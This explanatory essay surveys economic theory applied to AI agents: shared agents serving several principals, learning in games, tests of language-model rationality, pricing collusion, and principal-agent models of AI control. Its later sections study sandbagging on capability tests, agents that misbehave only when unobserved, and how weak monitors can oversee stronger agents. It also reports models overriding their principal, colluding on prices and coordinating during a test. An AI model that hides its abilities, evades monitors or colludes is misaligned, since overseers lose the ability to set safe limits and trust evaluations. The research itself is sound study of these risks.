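*w*₁ and *w*₂ are the principals' starting weights. *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities each principal's beliefs assigned to what the machine has observed, given its actions so far. *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the utilities each principal would now expect from the action. The machine therefore uses each principal's own beliefs to judge that principal's interests, and gives more weight to whoever predicted better. If the weights start equal and something happens that one principal thought 90% likely and the other 10%, the weights become 9 to 1 in the first principal's favour. If the two firms' values stay fixed, their agent would buy Z at equal weights, but X after an event that firm 1 thought 90% likely and firm 2 thought 10% likely.

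The paper's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. No machine that keeps fixed weights can give both of them 27.

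MIRI's *New paper* (2017), an announcement by the AI safety institute where Critch was a research fellow, called this a new result in the theory of conflict resolution, but economists had known the central idea for decades. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), Robert Wilson studied groups that share a risky payoff and disagree about the probabilities. To share efficiently, the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities in each state of the world. Each member's weight in a state is a fixed starting weight multiplied by the probability that the member gave that state. So if two members have equal starting weights and give a state probabilities of 90% and 10%, their weights are 9 to 1 if it occurs.

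*The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) corrected Wilson's main result about when such a group behaves like a single rational person. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, an article from the 1960s, had already treated a special case in which the group makes a series of decisions. In 2006, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed the long-run effect of the same shift in weights in markets. Traders with less accurate beliefs eventually consume almost nothing, provided that all traders are equally patient, total resources stay within bounds and the allocation is Pareto-optimal.

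Critch and Russell cite Harsanyi and several bargaining theorists, but not Wilson, Blume or Easley. This suggests that they rediscovered the result independently, although they may have read the earlier work.

Their contribution is best described as an extension of a known principle to machines that act. Wilson's groups divide wealth, while Critch's machine chooses actions that can affect what it observes later, may not see the full state of the world, and serves principals who can care about any feature of the whole history. The theorem gives a condition the machine must meet at every step. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) also built a simple agent of this kind and examined its behaviour in a simple environment.

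Critch noted that his proof needed only basic mathematics and took this as a sign that more easy results might be waiting in "machine implementable social choice theory". Earlier work weakens that inference, because it already contained the central part of his result. It doesn't make his paper redundant, though, because engineers who want to build a shared machine couldn't have taken the machine's step-by-step rule directly from a paper on dividing wealth.

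Economists have also questioned whether groups should want such bets. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that making everyone better off in their own judgment is a less convincing standard when their beliefs differ. In the cake example, Alice and Bob receive 40 in total if they split the cake and 30 if one of them gets all of it. A machine that follows the theorem would accept the bet even though, whatever the true probability of red, they can't both do better on average by betting.

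Critch listed several other limitations. A policy that ignores one principal entirely can be Pareto-optimal, so the principals still have to negotiate the starting weights. Each principal also needs to do better with an agreement than without one, and might gain by misreporting its beliefs or values. Critch recommended existing work on incentive compatibility as a starting point for addressing misreporting.

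### What the theorems take as given

All these theorems take as given whose preferences count. Developers train on feedback from annotators, who may be neither the system's users nor the people it affects. Kleine Buening and colleagues explicitly assume that annotators represent the relevant population. If two more people with the ranking B, C, A joined the five annotators above, B would beat A by four votes to three, so the choice of annotators can matter as much as the voting rule.

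The theorems also require a list of options. A voting rule can't choose a candidate who isn't on the ballot, but a purchasing agent could search for a fourth offer that both firms prefer to Z. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that this difference makes voting theory hard to transfer to language models, because they can produce a vast range of related answers and they change as developers collect feedback. Annotators compare only a tiny fraction of those answers. Halpern and colleagues add that the reward model has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and new people. Even if a voting rule has excellent properties on the answers that annotators saw, those properties may not hold for the rest.

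Finally, social choice theorists usually take preferences as fixed before the decision, but an AI system that talks to its principals can change their preferences. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that a personalised system will narrow what its users read and reinforce their existing views. Suppose an assistant persuades one of the three annotators who preferred A to rank the answers B, A, C. B then beats A and C by majority and wins the Borda count. Every rule discussed here would count the new ranking in the same way as the old one, whether the assistant had offered a good argument or misled the annotator.

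## Whether results about rational agents hold for trained ones

The theorems about shared agents assume players who have stable preferences and choose the best reply to what everyone else does. An AI agent's behaviour comes from training, in which engineers adjust a network's parameters until its outputs score well, without specifying preferences for it to maximise. Only if trained agents still behave like the players in the theorems can the two firms use decades of results, including a proof that their purchasing agent will choose the offer with the highest total value.

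### Learning in games

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning study how agents find their best replies, so they don't have to assume that agents have already found them. In fictitious play, an older game-theory model of this process that dates from 1951, an agent counts how often the other player has chosen each action, assumes those frequencies won't change, and picks the best reply to them. AI researchers more often build on Q-learning, in which an agent learns from experience how much reward each of its own actions tends to bring.

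Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, reviewed both traditions and concluded that researchers were pursuing different goals, often without saying which. They identified five:

1. Use learning as a way to calculate an equilibrium of a game.
2. Describe how people, animals or organisations learn.
3. Find sets of learning rules that are in equilibrium, so that no player would gain by switching to another rule.
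4. Design a team of agents that share one reward.
5. Design a single agent that earns a high reward among others that may also be learning.

These goals conflict, so one algorithm is unlikely to meet them all. A good model of human learning should repeat people's mistakes, which the designer of a profitable agent wants to avoid. The third goal is solely about whether an agent could gain by learning differently, but the designer of a team needn't ask this, because the designer decides how every member learns. If each of the two firms had its own agent, they would need answers to the third and fifth questions, because neither firm could choose how the other's agent learns.

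By 2006, extensions of Q-learning had done well in two-player games of complete conflict and in games where all the agents share one reward. They had done less well in games between these extremes, which include those between principals whose aims partly differ. One reason is that a simple Q-learner treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment, even though their behavior changes when they learn too.

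Two learners can fail to reach an equilibrium that is best for both. Suppose two firms each have an agent that must pick supplier P or Q, and each firm gains 1 if the agents pick the same supplier and 0 otherwise. Both agents use fictitious play. At the start, agent 1 leans slightly towards expecting Q, and agent 2 towards expecting P. The table shows each leaning as half an extra observation.

| Round | Agent 1's count for the other (P, Q) | Agent 1 picks | Agent 2's count for the other (P, Q) | Agent 2 picks |
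|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.5 | Q | 1.5, 1 | P |
| 2 | 2, 1.5 | P | 1.5, 2 | Q |
| 3 | 2, 2.5 | Q | 2.5, 2 | P |
| 4 | 3, 2.5 | P | 2.5, 3 | Q |

The agents swap suppliers every round and never match. In the long run each picks P half the time, as in the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, but in that equilibrium they would match half the time. Shoham and colleagues point out that most results in the field concern the play learners converge to, not what they earn. A little noise would help the agents match. If agent 1 picked P by mistake in round 3, for example, both would pick P from then on.

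Learners can also reach an equilibrium and do badly there. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and people care only about this overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and its partner then does best by dropping to 5. The undercutting continues until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, and get 2 each. Typical learning algorithms end up there, even though an agent's payoff never differs from the overall quality by more than 4.

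A learning algorithm with strong guarantees may still rule out cooperation. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the moves the others actually made. Many algorithms guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns a player more in each round whatever the other does, such an algorithm learns to defect, because regret doesn't account for how cooperating might have changed the other player's later moves.

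Shoham and colleagues illustrate the omission with a game in which the first player earns more from Down than from Up, whichever move the second player makes. A second player who learns to expect Down answers with Left, which pays the first player 2 and the second 1. If the first player keeps playing Up instead, the second learns to answer with Right, and they get 3 and 2. The first player's choices therefore teach the second what to play, as any agent's choices do when the other agents are also learning.

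These results come from small games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside "tabular" settings, where the algorithm can store a separate value for every situation. It can also settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. A language model faces far too many possible situations to store a value for each one.

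The standard definition of a game in this literature already includes a reward function for every agent, so better algorithms wouldn't settle whose aims a reward should express. Rawat contrasts economists, who put much of their effort into inferring objectives from data, with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute a good policy for it.

### How consistently language models choose

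Firms that buy a language model get an agent whose reward they never saw, but they can still test whether its choices look like those of an agent with stable preferences. Suppose a firm uses the model as a purchasing agent, and it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and will pay $1 for each swap to an option it prefers. In what economists call a money pump, a trader can swap the agent's X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, leaving it with X again but $3 poorer.

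*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews tests of this kind and the theorems behind them. An agent that buys bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B reveals that it likes A at least as much as B. Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that an agent's purchases are consistent with maximising some sensible utility function if and only if no chain of these revealed preferences leads to a contradiction, such as buying B on another day when A was cheaper than B.

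In a 2023 experiment that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5's average consistency score on this test exceeded 0.997 out of 1, higher than the scores of human subjects in comparable experiments. However, the model chose between only two goods on a limited number of budgets, so it had few chances to make inconsistent choices. A later study found that giving a model a persona such as "economist" made its choices substantially less consistent. Another, from 2026, found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though fewer when models reasoned at greater length before answering.

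*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested how twelve models choose among investments described by expected return and risk. Each model had to answer with a single token, the unit in which it produces text, so it couldn't reason first. The models almost always rejected investments that were worse in every respect, and their rankings were almost free of cycles. They were worse at ignoring irrelevant changes. Moving an option to a different place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly it preferred one of the original two. These shifts rarely reversed a choice unless the options were nearly tied.

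All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees, when choosing investments for a hypothetical portfolio. This bears on the theorem that several principals weaken a shared agent's incentives, which depends on the agent being risk-averse. The finding doesn't yet show that the theorem applies to these models, because the theorem concerns an agent's attitude to risk in its own pay. A model that picks cautious funds for a client may not value pay at all.

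Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model further to have particular attitudes to risk, and its later choices closely matched those targets. A principal can therefore choose some of its agent's preferences, which economists usually have to take as given. When several principals share an agent, this raises the question of which of them chooses its preferences.

### High-stakes games between models

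Consistent choices between investments don't show how a model behaves when the outcome depends on another agent. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,535 scenarios on topics such as autonomous weapons and election manipulation. A language model wrote the scenarios from a public catalogue of AI risks, fitting each to one of six standard two-player games. Each of 15 models played both sides. The table below shows the percentage of cases in which the two players reached the highest total welfare. It leaves out the sixth game, a control without any conflict, in which almost every model scored 100.

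| Game | What makes it hard | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, but both lose if both defect | 98 | 59 | 18 | 2 | 47 |
| Chicken | Standing firm pays only if the other side gives way | 92 | 91 | 91 | 54 | 77 |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 68 | 40 | 57 | 50 | 47 |
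| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best but risky if the other side plays safe | 70 | 31 | 85 | 20 | 57 |
| Coordination | Both simply want to match | 91 | 81 | 89 | 88 | 80 |

Across all the scenarios, the models reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time. That figure measures how good the outcomes were, not how rational the players were. In the prisoner's dilemma, an economist would predict Grok's 2% but not Claude's 98%. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate and also for both to play safe, so the theory doesn't predict one over the other.

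The models' sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem for the theorems. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit numerical payoffs to the stories, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 points. When they removed the prisoner's dilemma stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time. In coordination games with explicit payoffs, shuffling the options lowered the models' scores by 10.5 points. The rational players in the theorems would not respond to any of these changes, because the game stayed the same.

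Part of this sensitivity may be reasonable. A story about autonomous weapons gives a model reason to consider bystanders, whose interests the two players' payoffs leave out. Changing the order of a list harms nobody, so it gives a model no such reason to choose differently. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and providers withdrew two of them before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests. Such withdrawals put a practical limit on how stable a commercial model's preferences can be.

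The same researchers tried remedies from mechanism design on six models by describing them in the prompt. A trusted mediator who privately recommended actions to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, head-on crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages, because models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. Nothing outside the prompt enforced the contracts, whereas a real contract could physically prevent the crash. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a description of an institution.

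### Prices and bargains

Commercial experiments are closer to the firms' situation because each agent serves a seller or buyer. Suppose two sellers each set a high or low price, with these payoffs.

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Low | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is played once, both sellers charge the low price. If the sellers meet repeatedly, each can keep its price high until the other undercuts it, then charge the low price for ever. Let *γ* be the weight a seller gives to next month's profit relative to this month's. Keeping the price high is worth 3/(1 − *γ*), and undercutting is worth 4 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). High prices can therefore last if *γ* is at least 1/3. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that repeated games generally have a vast range of equilibria, which leaves open which one the players will reach.

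Language models instructed to be patient can reach high prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents settled about 22% above the one-shot equilibrium price, and their explanations gave avoiding price wars as the reason. Three agents reached 36% above it, four reached 11% and five only 3%. This mostly fits the theory, since collusion is usually harder to sustain among more sellers. But when a language model faced a Q-learner, coordination broke down and both moved towards competitive prices, because the Q-learner couldn't interpret the model's cooperative pricing. So how an opponent learned to play can matter as much as its payoffs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compares three remedies that a regulator might use: changing the agents' instructions, deducting expected damages from profits, and adding another active participant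 to the market.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison with an equilibrium. It reports 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The prompts included the payoff formulas and probabilities but no advice on strategy.

The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available value before counting the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 under equilibrium play. With delay counted, they lost between 21% and 34% of the value, depending on how patient the parties were.

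These results partly support Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's expectation that better models will act more like rational agents. The least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagship models. The flagships' profits were also closer to the best possible. But they took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the least capable models, so their timing was further from equilibrium.

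The agents also divided the gains only partly as theory predicts. In standard bargaining theory, the more patient party gets more, and the patience stated in the prompts explained 90% of the variation that the design accounted for. But the agent's manufacturer, which plays no role in the theory, also mattered. When a model bargained with a copy of itself under the same prompts, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's.

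A firm can also prompt its agent to bargain as if delay hurt the firm less than it does. This is strategic delegation, and the firm may lose its advantage once rivals do the same, as happened to Vickers's two owners.

Phelps and Ranson's shopping experiment, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal, is now mainly of historical interest. Their *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* argues in its abstract that principals can't remove such conflicts by training an agent to adopt the aims they want. The flagship models in Liang and Xu's experiment served their firms much more competently, but each prompt told the agent what its firm would earn and gave it no competing aim, so the experiment tested skill more than loyalty. Competent agents may still go beyond their assignments. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with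 one another during a test.

### Copies and readable code

AI agents can also do things that players in standard models can't. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that game theory needs new foundations because an AI agent can interact with copies of itself, and can read or run another agent's code before choosing how to act toward it.

When two principals buy the same product, their agents may be copies of each other, which can affect what each agent should do. Suppose the two sellers above use identical pricing agents. Each agent can reason that its copy will almost certainly do whatever it does, so it should choose the high price and get 3 instead of 1. Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning because it evaluates an action by what the agent should expect, given that it took that action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. One agent's choice doesn't cause the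 other's, so under this theory the low price is still better. Philosophers have disagreed about such cases since 1969, but their arguments give engineers little guidance on how to build an agent that follows either theory.

Evidence from language models is limited. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models instead of having each play itself, scores fell by 6 points on average. This doesn't necessarily mean that models recognise their copies, since two agents with the same habits will make matching choices more often anyway.

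Readable code can also make cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a result known as program equilibrium. In the version that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, two people each submit a computer program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. If both people submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate. With the payoffs in the price table, where High is cooperation and Low is defection, each person gets 3. Anyone who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither person can gain by switching.

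This approach is fragile because the programs must match exactly. Two firms' agents would defect against each other if their code differed by a single comment. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. With 1% probability it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after about 100 levels on average. Each level above then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets 4 in the 1% of cases where its opponent cooperates outright and 1 otherwise. It averages 1.03, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

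An agent that others can simulate has to consider that it may be in a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld use a game in which player 1 can give $10 to player 2. The money triples on the way, and player 2 may return any part of the $30. A selfish player 2 returns nothing, so player 1 gives nothing. But suppose player 1 can first run a copy of player 2 to see what it would do, and player 2 can't tell whether it is the copy or the real player. Player 2 then does better with a policy of returning $15 and keeping $15, because player 1 won't give it any money if the copy keeps everything.

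To weigh these possibilities, an agent needs a probability that it is the copy, and there is no agreed way to calculate one. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a car whose AI wakes in emergencies and does not remember earlier ones. Half of all drivers are good and cause one emergency each, while the rest are bad and cause two. Some philosophers say the AI should, on waking, put the chance that its driver is good at 1/2, because it knew beforehand that it would wake at least once. Others say 1/3, because two of every three awakenings happen with bad drivers. To a first approximation, 1/2 leads to good decisions when combined with evidential decision theory, and 1/3 does when combined with causal decision theory.

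Current models seem to do little of this reasoning, at least in writing. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it, and found such signs at an average rate of 0.34%.

Conitzer and Oesterheld are right that standard results leave these abilities out, but the history of program equilibrium suggests that studying them doesn't require a complete break with existing theory. They trace the idea to work from 1984, and its proof applies ordinary Nash equilibrium to the people who submit the programs. Existing theory doesn't explain how an agent could learn to cooperate in this way by itself. In experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, standard learning algorithms arrived at mutual defection even when the programs could respond to each other. Reading a language model's code would also help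 its rivals very little, because nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from its parameters, so they would have to run it and observe what it does.

### The "as if" defence

Economists can reply that they don't need to know what goes on inside an agent, because a theorem about utility applies to anything that behaves as if it maximised utility. Bergemann and colleagues compare the designer of a mechanism for AI with an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without understanding how bidders' brains produce their bids. One interpretation they offer is that "AI preferences" is only shorthand for coherent behaviour. They make this conditional on models' choices being coherent and stable, and they expect commercial pressure to make them more so.

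Afriat's theorem gives the defence a precise meaning, and some of the evidence supports it. Models' choices seldom form cycles, and the flagship models in Liang and Xu's experiment never signed a losing contract. Perfect consistency would also be an unfair standard, since economists' advice on auctions is useful even though people aren't perfectly consistent.

The defence is weaker when the rules change. A utility function that fits a model's past choices is useful to a designer only if it also predicts what the model will do under a new contract or voting rule. For language models, a new rule usually arrives as new text in the prompt, and Cobben and colleagues found that new text can change a model's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. A designer who estimated preferences from the games presented as stories would have predicted far too much cooperation in the games that gave only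 the payoffs. This is less of a problem in auction design, because reading the auction rules doesn't usually change bidders' preferences.

Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every coherence axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims. An agent that chooses coherently when acting alone may also be unable to predict another agent well enough to find a best reply. Some of the models that played stag hunt may have had stable preferences but wrong expectations about their partner.

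The theorems of common agency describe an agent that serves two firms and compares their offers using a single set of preferences. A model that buys for firm 1 in one message and for firm 2 in the next may not have such a set, even if it is consistent in each role. Andrews recommends testing a model's consistency within one role at a time, because it isn't clear that its judgments should agree across roles. Liang and Xu gave each agent one firm to serve, and Buchanan and Foster measured what models choose when they have nobody's preferences to follow, so neither experiment can show whether an agent serving two firms would behave as the theorems require.

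## Whether the results hold when the agent is more capable than its principals

Principal-agent theory can also fail to apply when the agent is too capable. In most principal-agent models, the agent has private information, but the principal reasons just as well and can predict how the agent will respond to any contract. The two firms can't make that prediction if their purchasing agent can think of moves that neither of them would.

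In 2020, the two researchers who had asked Christiano about rents looked for economic models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found two papers. Economists seldom model limited rationality, and when they do, they usually limit both sides equally or give the principal the advantage. In a typical model, the principal is a firm that offers contracts to less rational customers and profits from their mistakes.

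One reader pointed out that the researchers hadn't described how they searched, which matters when a conclusion depends on finding no papers. But some later work fits the pattern. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025), the agent may choose an action slightly worse than its best reply, and even a small shortfall can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) is about delegating to AI systems, but it assumes that the principal knows how the world works and the agent is mistaken about it. Both models are better suited to a chatbot that misunderstands its task than to an agent more capable than its principal.

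The two researchers also found the models brittle. Each model describes one tightly specified relationship, and a small change in its assumptions can change the conclusion. For example, the gold miner's rent disappears once his employer can fine him $10. The researchers therefore expected no general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be.

### Actions the principal doesn't know about

Nearly all the models the researchers found assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they leave out a kind of accident that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has described. In his example, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it develops a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The people would have forbidden this if they had thought of it. Daniel Garrett, an economist the researchers consulted,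 agreed that one can infer little about such accidents from the modest rents in standard models, except that economists haven't been much interested in them.

A few economists have modelled unaware principals. In one paper, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of the employer's future profits. The worker does so, and the employer suffers. The researchers thought this conclusion followed too directly from the assumption to be very informative. People disagree about the assumption itself, that designers will overlook a catastrophic action. Yann LeCun, for example, thinks that simple terms in a system's objective can easily rule out harmful actions, and no agency model could show whether he had overlooked one.

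In the comments, Hanson denied calling the literature strong evidence against Christiano's scenario, and repeated that he had only placed the burden of argument on those who consider AI a special case. He added that real principals often overlook things, so if models without unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build models that include it. He concluded that either unawareness about AI is very different from the ordinary kind, or modelling it would be a real contribution, and he thought the critics should produce some examples. He didn't mind if the conclusions followed directly from the assumptions, since the same is true of supply and demand. He also objected that anyone can dismiss any theory by calling its assumptions unproven.

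The researchers conceded that some accident scenarios involve far more unawareness than people have experienced so far, and that this counts against those scenarios. But they thought this unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden, massive gap in intelligence.

Hanson is right that simple models can be useful. Supply and demand is a favourable example, though, because economists can observe prices and quantities and correct their estimates, whereas there is no data on actions that nobody has thought of. The historical record he relies on also comes from agents of roughly human ability, so it is a good guide to AI agents only while they stay near that level.

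### Enforcing the contract

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had objected that Hanson's argument requires enforceable contracts, which advanced AI might make impossible. Textbook models assume that a court will enforce the contract. The two researchers considered this assumption reasonable if AI systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing, but not if the police and the army can't restrain the agent. Economists also study contracts that both sides keep for the sake of future business, but a system that powerful might prefer to copy itself or coerce people instead.

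They added that people would soon stop using AI if they couldn't enforce their agreements with it. A commenter found this plausible but debatable. To stop, people would have to notice the failure and still be able to switch the systems off.

Another commenter thought Armstrong had taken the word "contract" too literally. In the commenter's view, people will delegate to AI by shaping its motivations, and no court is needed because a system has reason to preserve the motivations it already has. But this requires the principal to be able to install the right motivations, which is the alignment problem the contract was supposed to solve.

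The researchers also considered economic models of delegation without wages, where the principal only restricts what the agent may do. They doubted these models would help, because they assume the restrictions hold. Six years later, such restrictions are central to the most detailed economic model of AI agents discussed here.

### An agent that can hide what it can do

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper from September 2026, Bergemann and colleagues study a designer who doesn't know what an AI agent wants or what it can do. The agent's type describes its aims, its beliefs, the actions it can take, and how much it will learn about the situation before acting. The designer has only a probability for each possible type.

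The interaction has four steps:

1. The designer commits to rules that attach rewards or prohibitions to actions, depending on what the agent reports.
2. The agent, which knows its own type, makes its report.
3. The designer's rules recommend what the agent should do in each situation it might encounter.
4. The agent privately learns more about the situation and acts.

"Report" here includes anything the agent does before deployment that affects its later treatment, such as its score on a safety test. An agent can hide ability by failing a test on purpose (sandbagging), but it can't fake ability by passing a test that is beyond it. Ordinary models of hidden information lack this asymmetry.

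A good set of rules has to make the agent both honest and obedient. It also has to deter the agent from combining lies with disobedience, such as by pretending it can't do something dangerous, receiving looser rules as a result, and then doing it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds for a single designer, with obedience added to truthful reporting. The usual argument works because a more capable agent can send any message that a less capable one could, so the truthful version of the rules makes no new lies possible.

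The agent doesn't have to understand any of this to behave strategically. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, the systems they keep may be the ones that misbehave only when unobserved.

The claim that ability can't be faked is mostly convincing, but a model that saw the test questions in training may appear more capable than it is. The claim also doesn't extend to aims, since a misaligned agent can behave well during a test.

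### Whether abler agents are better aligned

Suppose an agent decides how much of a raw material a firm buys. The right amount is *θ* thousand tonnes, where *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent learns *θ* but the firm doesn't. The firm's loss is the square of the gap between the amount bought and *θ*. The agent's bias, *b*, is how much more than *θ* it would like to buy.

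The firm can limit the size of the order. If it knows *b*, and *b* is at most 1/2, the best limit is 1 − *b*. If *b* is 0.25, the limit is 0.75. It binds whenever *θ* is above 0.5, and the right amount in those cases averages 0.75. This reduces the firm's expected loss by a third compared with no limit.

Now suppose the firm has one of two agents, each equally likely. The less able agent can order at most 0.9, and the abler one can order 1. The result depends on which agent is more biased.

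| | Bias of the less able agent | Bias of the abler agent | Ideal limits (less able, abler) | Best limits the firm can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agent is less biased | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Abler agent is more biased | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.71 for both |

If the more capable agent is less biased, the firm can test for ability and give the agent that passes a looser limit. The more capable agent has no reason to fail on purpose, because failing would get it a tighter limit. The less capable agent would like the looser limit but can't pass the test. The firm does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

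If the abler agent is more biased, the firm would like to restrict it more tightly, but the agent can escape the restriction by deliberately failing the test. The firm therefore does best to set one limit for both agents, at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, and gains nothing from testing. Bergemann and colleagues prove general versions of both results for a continuous range of abilities, but they consider only rules that set an upper limit.

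They compare these rules with the published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which make deployment depend on a model's measured capabilities. If higher scores lead to tighter restrictions, a model that would gain from fewer restrictions has an incentive to score badly.

Under the second result, a firm that can't learn what its agent is capable of can still gain from a sensible limit. In the example, the common limit makes the firm's expected loss 12% higher than it would be with full knowledge, but 26% lower than with no limit.

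The first result is also less reassuring than it sounds because it requires the designer to know how bias varies with ability. Some people expect more capable systems to converge on human values, while others expect them to become more dangerous. Testing for ability is useful in only one of these cases, and a test of ability alone can't show which one applies.

### A weak monitor for a stronger agent

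The same paper considers a human who uses a weaker AI system to supervise a stronger one. The weak monitor doesn't know *θ* and can't do the job itself, but it can see the stronger agent's bias exactly, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, *w*, so it would like the agent to buy *θ* + *w*.

The human can let the monitor approve or reject the agent's involvement, choose which actions to permit, or set the agent's rewards. More power lets the monitor correct the agent more precisely, but towards the monitor's own aim. Suppose *w* is 0.1, so a monitor with full control of the rewards always gets the agent to buy 0.1 too much. Suppose also that the agent's bias is 0.3 with probability *p* and otherwise zero. According to the paper's formulas, the human should then use approval if *p* is below about 9%, permissions if it is between 9% and 12%, and rewards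 if it is above 12%.

Bergemann and colleagues then show how the human can get exactly the right amount by choosing the menu of rewards the monitor must pick from. Each item on the menu is meant for an agent with a particular bias, so the monitor in effect reports the agent's bias by picking an item.

An item meant for bias *r* deducts 2*r* from the agent's reward for every unit it buys. An agent with true bias *b* then behaves as if its bias were *b* − *r*. If the monitor picks the item that matches the agent's bias, the deduction cancels the bias and the agent buys *θ*.

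If the menu offered nothing else, a monitor that wants 0.1 too much would understate the agent's bias by 0.1 and get nearly what it wants. To prevent this, each item also permits two extreme actions outside the ordinary range of 0 to 1: buying *E*, which is more than 1, and buying 1 − *E*, a negative amount, which here would mean selling stock.

The rewards for these actions make the agent prefer *E* to buying 1 exactly when *θ* + *b* − *r* is above 1. This never happens if the monitor is honest, because *θ* is at most 1. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, it happens whenever *θ* is above 0.9. If the monitor overstates the bias, the agent chooses the other extreme when *θ* is low.

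The table shows what the monitor can expect if its own bias is 0.1, the agent's is 0.3, and *E* is 1.6.

| Bias the monitor reports | What the agent does | Monitor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the truth) | Buys the right amount | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | Buys 0.1 too much, or 1.6 if *θ* is above 0.9 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | Buys 0.1 too little, or sells 0.6 if *θ* is below 0.1 | 0.092 |

Honesty costs the monitor a little, because it doesn't get the extra 0.1, but either lie costs it more.

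To see how large *E* must be, suppose the monitor understates the bias by a tiny amount *d*. In nearly every case, the purchase moves slightly closer to what the monitor wants, which saves it about 2*wd*. But in a fraction *d* of cases the agent buys *E*, and the monitor's loss rises from *w*² to about (*E* − 1 − *w*)². Honesty is better if

(*E* − 1 − *w*)² − *w*² > 2*w*,

which means that *E* must exceed 1 + *w* + √(*w*² + 2*w*). For a bias of 0.1, the square root is about 0.458, so *E* must exceed about 1.56. If *E* were only 1.5, a slight understatement would pay. The paper proves that the same condition deters larger lies too, and that an *E* large enough for one bias works for every smaller bias in either direction. The human therefore needs to know only the greatest bias the monitor might have.

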